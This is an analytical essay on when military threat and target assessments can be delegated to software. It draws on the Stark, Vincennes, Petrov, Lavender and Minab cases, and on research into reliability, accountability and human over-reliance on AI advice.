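On the evening of 17 May 1987, the Stark was in international waters in the Persian Gulf, well outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. At eight o'clock an American radar aircraft warned the ship that an Iraqi Mirage fighter was approaching. The warning travelled by data link through a second ship in port in Bahrain, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Other people had therefore identified the aircraft before the Stark's crew had to think about it, and had labelled it friendly because Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States. More than an hour later the Mirage turned towards the Stark and fired two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors.

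The sensors had worked, and the aircraft was an Iraqi Mirage. But the word "friendly" also included a prediction of what its pilot would do. That prediction could go out of date at any moment, and the crew didn't reassess it in time when the aircraft manoeuvred to attack. They had their own radar, so they were well placed to notice. They had known about the Mirage for over an hour, but had only a few minutes between its turn and the first hit.

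Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the US Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, he concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it before the first hit if the crew had used it properly. The investigators accused the captain of "laxness", and he and the weapons officer left the Navy without a court-martial. A House committee also investigated, but the Naval Institute gives its report less weight because the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors, while the Navy questioned everyone involved.

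The Iraqi pilot may have made a mistake too. Iraq said he was sure that his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq considered every ship hostile. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that tracking data from the Stark, the radar aircraft and two other ships put the frigate 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone. A fast jet covers that distance in a minute or two. If Iraq's account is true, the pilot trusted that the ship was "inside the zone" and the crew trusted that the plane was "friendly", and each classification was either out of date or wrong from the start.

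### The wrong track number

Less than 14 months later, an American crew in the same waters made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner as it climbed slowly along a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was a fighter descending towards them at high speed. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired. The missiles destroyed the airliner nine miles away and killed all 290 people on board.

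Rear Admiral William Fogarty and a team of naval officers carried out the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which the Secretary of Defense approved that August. The investigation found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The newspaper's *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, as saying the captain "never received the clear evidence" he needed to rule out an attack. Endsley has suggested that better information about the altitude might have prevented the disaster. The ship already had that information, but it didn't reach the captain correctly.

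Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more specific reason. Rogers knew this aircraft as track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was tracking the same airliner as 4131. The Aegis computer identified the two tracks as one aircraft, kept the number from the Sides, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone looked it up and answered that it was flying at 450 knots and descending. This was true of the American jet, but the airliner was flying at 360 knots and climbing.

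People misinterpreted the information, but the machine's design made that mistake easier. Rogers asked a reasonable question and got an accurate answer, and neither he nor the person who answered had reason to suspect that the number now referred to something else. Anyone who looked at the airliner's own track could have found out, but they had little time. Even at 360 knots, an aircraft nine miles away arrives in a minute and a half.

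David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. His own radar showed it climbing gradually, and he detected none of the electronic emissions he would expect from an F-14 fighter. He assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his, and didn't transmit his assessment. He was probably right about the equipment, but the Vincennes's crew understood the situation less accurately than their equipment's data allowed, and he couldn't see that from another ship. If he had reported what he saw, someone might have looked again.

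It would be natural to conclude from the Stark that crews should be more suspicious, and from the Vincennes that they should be less so. Suppose an approaching aircraft is either an attacker that will kill 37 people, as on the Stark, or an airliner carrying 290, and that firing would certainly destroy it. Let *p* be the probability that it is an attacker. Counting only lives, a captain should fire if

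37 × *p* > 290 × (1 − *p*),

which means if *p* is above about 89%. If the attacker might kill 300 of the crew, the threshold falls to about 49%. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. A better estimate of *p* reduces both, and for that somebody has to go back to the evidence.

### Five missiles

Petrov went back to the evidence, or at least asked whether it made sense. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. The National Park Service recounts that the system reported five missiles coming from the United States, and that Petrov judged this a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and the cause turned out to be a satellite that had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

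Stanislav Petrov's training had led him to expect an all-out attack, and he didn't completely trust the fairly new warning system, according to WGBH (2017). "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he told the Washington Post in an interview quoted by the National Security Archive. Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, was designed to detect launches, but it had no information about how the United States would be likely to begin a nuclear war or how far to trust a recently installed system.

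Bayes' rule shows why these grounds were good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that Oko raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and that a real attack would come on one night in 100,000. An alarm is then about 100 times more likely to be false than real. Suppose also that half of all false alarms would show only a few missiles, but only one real attack in 50 would. Seeing five missiles then multiplies the odds of a false alarm by 25, to about 2,500 to 1. An officer who considered only how rarely the system made mistakes would have greatly overestimated the chance of an attack.

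RFE/RL adds that ground-based radars didn't confirm the launches, even minutes later. This was independent evidence, but it must have been weak at first, because ground-based radar can't detect a missile that is still below the horizon. Petrov decided less than five minutes after the alert, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* describes the decision as largely a guess. He couldn't relax until about 23 minutes had passed, when the missiles would have landed.

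The guess could have been wrong, since an accidental launch, or an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership before the main attack, might also have involved only a few missiles. The Stark's crew may well have relied on background knowledge in much the same way, assuming that Iraqi pilots don't attack American ships, and it misled them.

It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, which RFE/RL says would probably have led to nuclear war. But Peace Magazine reports that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff's headquarters. Petrov withheld his confirmation, and nobody can say what his superiors would have done with it. When Peace Magazine described the episode, the Russian government had neither acknowledged nor denied it, so there was no official inquiry to compare with his account.

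### Twenty seconds for each name

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes a program of that name reportedly used by the Israeli military, based on what Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist. By their account, the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many characteristics of a militant the person matched, and people with high scores became potential targets. Petrov had one alarm to consider, while this list held as many as 37,000 names at one point, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation. The data also included some civil defence workers, who might resemble militants in some of the ways the program measured.

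In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, Abraham writes that early in the war the army didn't require officers who received a name marked by the Lavender program to check why it had chosen that person or to examine the intelligence behind the choice. This is uncertainty absorption by a machine, because the conclusion was passed on without its evidence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to make sure the target was male.

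Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or about 10 hours each for 20 people. The officers also said that Lavender was known to be right only about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names would be wrong. Checking that the target is a man can't distinguish a militant from a male civil defence worker. It finds an error only when Lavender has marked a woman, so if 95% of the wrong names belonged to men, it would catch 185 of the 3,700.

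Abraham also claimed, according to The Conversation, that a system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on Lavender's list and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. Such a program could track a person accurately even if Lavender had listed them by mistake.

The Israeli military disputes the officers' account of human involvement. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military's statement didn't deny that Lavender exists. Fortune couldn't verify what the unnamed officers said.

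These accounts are partly compatible, because a human could have approved every strike and spent only 20 seconds on each. The military's statement that humans decide therefore doesn't show that the reviewers looked at anything the program hadn't already processed. The officers' statements leave open how typical such short checks were. Records of how many names the reviewers rejected, and on what evidence, would help settle both points.

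### A school beside a naval base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. According to press reports, American officials have confirmed that the United States was involved.

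The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base that still occupied the same block. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 someone put up a fence between the building and the base, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. All this was visible in public satellite images by 2026, and the school had had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly used those records to produce the coordinates without checking them against current images.

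In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Tim Kaine cites reports that an analyst questioned the assessment as early as 2019 and that the military kept revalidating the site as a target anyway (Kaine (2026)). The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems didn't share information with one another. If officers read the note and dismissed it, they may have lacked time or judgement, but if nobody who chose targets saw it, even a careful officer could not have taken it into account.

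Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that databases also gave users general warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts appeared in the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If this is right, software prompted people to check the intelligence and they didn't. The warnings may not have helped much to find the school, though. If 900 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, it would give nobody a reason to check this one first.

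Accounts differ on the part AI played. Maven, the software that combines intelligence and helps match targets with weapons, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder says that Anthropic's language model Claude, which was part of Maven at the time, suggested about that many on the first day. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's report, but its headline mentions only AI as a cause.

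Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* hold people responsible. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with earlier American strikes, which evidently did not involve a language model: one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

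"Over-reliance on AI" could mean that officers assumed the software had checked the records, that they let it replace analysts who would have compared old and new photographs, or only that it let them attack faster than they could review targets. Each would need a different remedy. In all three cases, software that started from a record listing the site as a naval base could rank the target and choose a weapon correctly and still send the missile to a school. Correcting the record would have required information from outside it, such as a recent photograph.

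At 1,000 targets a day, there is one every 86 seconds, which leaves very little time to check each one again. But unlike the captain of the Vincennes, American planners weren't reacting to something already flying towards them. Kaine describes the targets as preselected. Comparing photographs might have taken an afternoon, and about seven years passed between the analyst's reported doubts and the strike.

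No published inquiry has established the cause. In March, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026) that they didn't yet know why the military had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, and Central Command kept them. An American official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Other sources complained to CNN that leaders hadn't ordered a standard review of all the intelligence about the strike. The official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). When Fox News asked President Trump that month whether he would release them, he said he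 doubted there could be a conclusive report. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon hadn't released the findings as of 26 November.

### Who could have corrected the error

| Case | Where an error arose | Who had evidence against it | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | People kept an identification after it stopped being a guide to intent | The ship's crew | A few minutes |
| Vincennes | People misread or misattributed correct data | Carlson on the Sides; anyone who checked the airliner's track | A few minutes at most |
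| Petrov | A satellite system mistook sunlight for launches | Petrov | Under 25 minutes |
| Lavender | Reportedly in the program's scores | Anyone who opened the underlying intelligence | Reportedly about 20 seconds a name |
| Minab | An outdated record; the inquiry's findings are unreleased | An analyst; anyone with current images | Years |

Both people and machines made errors of interpretation, so adding or removing a human interpreter wouldn't have prevented all of them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the false assumptions behind civilian deaths often go unchallenged, and that AI which only copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. He thinks checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. A later check can't help the people already hit, but it could protect others from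 the same mistake. CNN's sources say that Central Command shared what it learned from the Minab interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still ordering strikes that the information might have helped them get right.

Petrov's alarm is the only one that somebody certainly corrected. He had grounds for doubt that didn't come from the satellite system, and some minutes to think about them. Lavender's reviewers apparently had neither. The crew of the Stark had little time once the Mirage turned, and they didn't use the evidence on their own radar. Even having both evidence and time wasn't always enough. The analyst who questioned the Minab record seems to have had both, but the people choosing targets either never heard the doubt or weren't persuaded by it. Carlson chose not to radio the Vincennes because he trusted a machine he couldn't see.

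These five cases can't provide an error rate for people or for machines. They are famous because they ended in disaster or narrowly avoided one, and Petrov might be remembered very differently, if at all, had the missiles been real. Two ships' mistakes in the Gulf would imply a much higher error rate if American crews had assessed 1,000 aircraft there in those years than if they had assessed 100,000. Calculating a rate would also require records of ordinary days, including the aircraft that crews identified correctly and the unpublicized false alarms that officers dismissed.

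## When an assessment can be delegated

Suppose an army did keep records of ordinary days, and they showed that its officers misidentified 15 of every 100 aircraft, while a program with the same radar data misidentified five. Requiring an officer to make the identification would then cause ten more mistakes per 100 aircraft. If one mistake in 20 killed somebody, one more person would die for every 200 aircraft. It would be hard to justify those deaths on the grounds that the officer understood the situation.

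This is the best case for delegation. The program doesn't need to understand anything, but somebody must know which identifications were right, and future aircraft must resemble those in the records.

### Trusting a reliable process

Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism. On this view, people are entitled to a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if they can't explain how the process works. Most of us trust our eyesight in this way. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) applies the idea to algorithms, extending earlier work on computer simulations such as *Grounds for trust* (2019). On its account, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time.

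By "reliable", Durán means that an algorithm would perform well over an appropriate range of cases, including some that haven't come up yet, so a good track record is only part of it. The evidence for reliability comes from technical tests, from how well the algorithm's categories fit established science, and from other experts' attempts to replicate its results. We trust microscopes for similar reasons, since their makers relied on the laws of optics and trained people judge what they show.

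Durán's warning example is a 2016 program that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Durán reads its score of 0.954 as being right about 95% of the time, but a score of this kind is the chance that the program rates a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other. When the developers retrained the program with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original program had evidently found some difference between the two sets. Durán argues that the developers still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of their face. What counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions that the program left out. The difference might even have come from where the developers got the photographs.

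A system can also be reliable in one place but not another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggests diagnoses and treatments for cancer patients, succeeded in the American market. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. The local doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but a hospital in Seoul couldn't rely on the system's American record alone.

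Even a program that is right on average may give no sign that it is wrong in the present case. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) therefore also asks for the ability to identify and communicate when an output is less reliable. Without it, a commander is in the position of Queloz and Beckmann's doctor, who can't tell whether the program is wrong about her unusual patient. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving people "defeasible" reasons to act on an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn. That seems right, but somebody has to recognise that evidence, and a leader who has received only a conclusion often won't.

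### Judgements that nobody can check in time

In *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) accepts reliabilism for programs that recognise objects. If a program labels a shape as a tank, an operator can check the picture. Pfaff objects to applying reliabilism to plans and to judgments about what an enemy intends. Nobody can know beforehand whether a plan will work, and the result may not show whether the plan was good. A plan that fails may have been the best one available, and one that succeeds may have relied on a coincidence in the data.

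General Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War illustrates the difficulty. Grant took the city after leaving his supply lines behind, moving between two enemy forces and crossing the Mississippi without a protected line of retreat, all against accepted principles. Pfaff thinks Grant saw possibilities that others missed, but allows that he may simply have gambled under political pressure, and we can't tell which from one victory.

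Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as what type of vehicle is in a photograph, has a right answer that more data and computing power can help find. A mystery, such as what the enemy is up to, may stay unsolved however much data arrives. Some predictions are puzzles. For example, a program can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile follows well-understood physical laws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also draws this distinction.

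One outcome can't refute a forecast of 80%, but users can check a program's record over many such forecasts, because the events should happen about 80% of the time. With 64 forecasts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 64) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If only 70% of the events happened, the program would be two standard errors off, which is enough to make its users suspicious.

A program that forecasts which road a supply convoy will take might collect 64 results in a few weeks, but one that forecasts whether a neighbour will start a war will never collect that many. The enemy may also change its habits once the forecasts start to work. And acting on a forecast can destroy the evidence needed to score it. If a patrol takes another road to avoid a forecast ambush, it doesn't find out whether there was an ambush on the first.

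Some uncertainty would remain with any amount of data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a coin. Someone who has flipped it enough times to know that it is fair still can't tell how it will land next time.

### Measuring fit

Pfaff instead proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits the environment it works in. The idea comes from biology. A mosquito has very little intelligence, but it can sense what it needs and detect threats, and that is enough for the species to survive. On this view, a headquarters only has to fit its environment better than its competitors do.

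Fit has three parts. Representational fit is how well the system shows what is there, at a useful level of detail and with its uncertainty visible. Inferential fit is how good its explanations are, including whether they account for the evidence, agree with what else people know and help someone decide. Adaptive fit is how good the resulting decisions are, and how well the system learns from them and finds alternatives when things change.

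Some of this is easy to measure. To assess how well a program detects anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of its detections that are real) with recall *R* (the share of real cases that it detects):

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The same score works for trucks. If there are 40 trucks in an area and a program marks 50 objects, of which 36 are trucks, then *P* is 0.72, *R* is 0.9 and the score is 0.8. To calculate this, somebody has to know that there were 40 trucks. The organisers of an exercise know because they parked the trucks themselves, but in a war it may take weeks to find out, or nobody may ever find out.

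Inferential fit is harder. Pfaff would have the staff list competing explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is going on, and score each by how much of the evidence it explains, leaves unexplained or contradicts. This is sensible. In the market example, the baker's illness would explain the shut bakery but not the empty square. But the scores are the staff's opinions, so they partly measure how persuasive the machine's explanation is. Pfaff concedes that the score for how well an explanation guides action may be subjective, since it depends on how much risk a commander will accept.

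A related measure, "cognitive resonance", is more worrying. Pfaff takes it from Putnoki and Orosz, who define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the French generals of 1940, a program that wrongly predicted no major attack through the Ardennes would have scored close to 1. Pfaff warns elsewhere in the monograph that trusting output because it agrees with experience can reinforce biases, which seems a good reason not to use this measure by itself.

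To measure adaptive fit, the staff would rescore the system after every cycle of decisions and follow the trend. This comes closest to a real test, but Pfaff says nobody can fully assess a decision until someone has carried it out. The measure therefore depends on outcomes, which were also the problem with reliabilism. The framework gives designers a useful list of things to ask about, but Pfaff doesn't report trying it on a working system, and only a few of its measures could show that a confident, well-liked system was wrong.

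### Answering for a decision

People want more than accuracy from someone who decides about them. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) gives the example of a computer that rejects a credit card application without explanation. The applicant who asks "why?" wants a justification, and a description of the calculation that caused the rejection wouldn't be one.

An officer who orders a strike may likewise have to justify it to a superior, a court or the survivors. "The program is right 95% of the time" is a good reason for deciding which photograph to look at first, but it can't explain why the officer chose this building, because it applies equally to every target on the list. A reason specific to the building can explain the choice, and other people can check it. "This building is part of a naval base" was a specific reason for the strike at Minab, and anyone with a recent photograph could have shown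 that it was false.

A reliabilist can reply that people often make up their reasons afterwards, and that a program that gives no reasons might still kill fewer bystanders. That is possible, and if careful tests showed fewer deaths, insisting on reasons would be hard to defend. But the argument from responsibility requires less than it may seem to. *Deep opacity and AI* asks for justification "to an extent", not a full account of the machine's workings, and the interpreter's one sentence about the bakery would meet that standard.

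Delegation also raises the question of who answers for a mistake. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to be dangerous. Pfaff describes the resulting dilemma. If commanders answer for what they *should* have known, they may avoid useful systems that they can't fully understand. If they answer only for what they *could* have known, the machine's opacity may become an excuse for human failures. A partial solution is to hold commanders responsible for the decision to delegate, including whether they asked where the system had been tested and what it does badly.

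Governments have been much vaguer. After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A Russian-language article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent risks from AI and always keep it under human control, but that sentence doesn't mention military decisions.

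As Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the agreement will work. "Involved" could describe someone who examined the evidence or someone who only pressed a button. Bessent's first statement covers every military decision, but his second covers only major actions. Neither defines a major action or specifies whether a recommendation counts as a decision. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names were involved, and the people who ordered the strike at Minab presumably were too.

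### Remedies and what they cost

A person who reviews a machine's answers improves accuracy only by correcting more of them than they spoil. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts people before they can simply accept an answer. About 200 people tried to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people still accepted a good deal of it.

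They also liked the most effective designs least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) treats this as a general trade-off and adds that too much interruption can make people perform worse.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

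These results support delegating an assessment when the machine is clearly better at it, as long as somebody has established that it is. The AI in those experiments is now old. With a much better model, a person's intervention would presumably do harm on more tasks, unless people also became better at telling when to intervene.

Later evidence on forcing people to think is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three methods of forcing participants to think failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If that holds more widely, such methods may be least effective for these people, even though they need them most.

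In five studies with 731 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Following a marked path through a maze, for example, is easier than finding one. The patrol leader can check whether the bakery is shut by walking past it, but checking a page of argument about when the attack will come may take as long as working out the answer from scratch.

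Another design sets out the evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one, much as the interpreter's card did for the shopkeeper and the bus driver. In a 2024 experiment, Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions this way than with a recommendation. Participants relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely to disregard it when it was right. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2025 study of analysts in a working cybersecurity centre, who used language models to make sense of alerts rather than to reach final verdicts. The 2025 study also advises showing evidence instead of recommendations.

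If judging first adds one minute per report, a staff that handles 1,000 reports a day needs almost 17 more hours of work daily. Conklin and colleagues cite 2023 figures in which cybersecurity teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, said 83% were false alarms, and couldn't deal with 67% of them. Spending a minute on each alert would take about 75 hours a day.

For submarines, they propose having software handle more of the alerts when the crew is busiest. The software would save everything it handled for a later audit and still regularly send some items to a person. They haven't tested the design. Its central claim is that a submarine's own instruments can predict when its crew will review alerts badly, which they describe as a hypothesis.

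Random checks may be the quickest remedy. Suppose a program reads 1,000 reports a day, and an officer assesses a random 50 of them before seeing the program's answers. At two minutes each, this takes 100 minutes, compared with 33 hours for all of them. After 20 days the officer has assessed 1,000 reports, which is enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, if somebody can establish the right answers. But if the program made two disastrous errors in those 20 days, the officer had only about a 10% chance of checking at least one of them.

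The officer would also stay in practice. The best evidence I would expect to bear on that comes from pilots, whose airlines automated early.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, and this seemed to depend on how actively they followed the flight while the automation was flying. An officer who only watches a program work may therefore lose the ability to interpret before the ability to operate the equipment. The experiment didn't compare practice schedules, so it doesn't show how many reports an army's officers should assess unaided.

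### Sorting three tasks

Delegation is safest when someone can check the answers, conditions stay close to those of the tests, people can undo the resulting actions, and the evidence remains available to anyone who begins to doubt. A task needn't meet all four conditions equally well. A minor, reversible action can make up for an answer that nobody can check, but if the action is irreversible, the task should meet the other three conditions more fully.

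| | Counting vehicles | Summarising reports | Judging intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the answer | Quick, from the image | Possible, against the originals | Seldom possible in time |
| Stability of conditions | Good until the terrain, weather or camouflage changes | Fair, but readers' questions change | Poor, because the enemy adapts |
| Undoing the result | Easy before anyone acts on the count | Easy before anyone acts on the summary | Easy for a detour, impossible for a strike |
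| Keeping the evidence | Store the image | Link each claim to its report | Hard, since some of it is in people's heads |

An army can delegate counting vehicles to a program that it has tested on images similar to the ones the program will analyze. Probasco and colleagues warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston wouldn't necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Someone should also check some of the images in which the program found no vehicles.

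Summarising can be delegated only in part. A program can reasonably condense a hundred routine reports if the originals remain available and someone regularly compares a few of them with the summary. The program is more likely to keep details like the flooded ford if the reader says what the summary is for. When a decision depends on one sentence in the summary, the reader should open the report behind it, which takes a minute or two.

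Judging intent meets the conditions least well, but parts of it can still be delegated to a machine. Staff can use a model to generate explanations they haven't thought of and to search for evidence against the one they favour. How much they should rely on its conclusion depends on what they plan to do. If a safe detour would add ten minutes, a patrol might as well accept a model's warning, even if nobody can check it. A commander who plans to fire because of the same warning needs to see what it is based on and look for an innocent explanation.

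Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The Stark's crew had only a few minutes after the Mirage turned, and a rule that a person must always examine the evidence first could have caused as many deaths as it prevented. When time is that short, a commander can make the judgement beforehand by authorising an automatic defence against particular threats in places where almost nothing else would look the same on radar. The Vincennes was not in such a place, because it was beneath a civilian air corridor.
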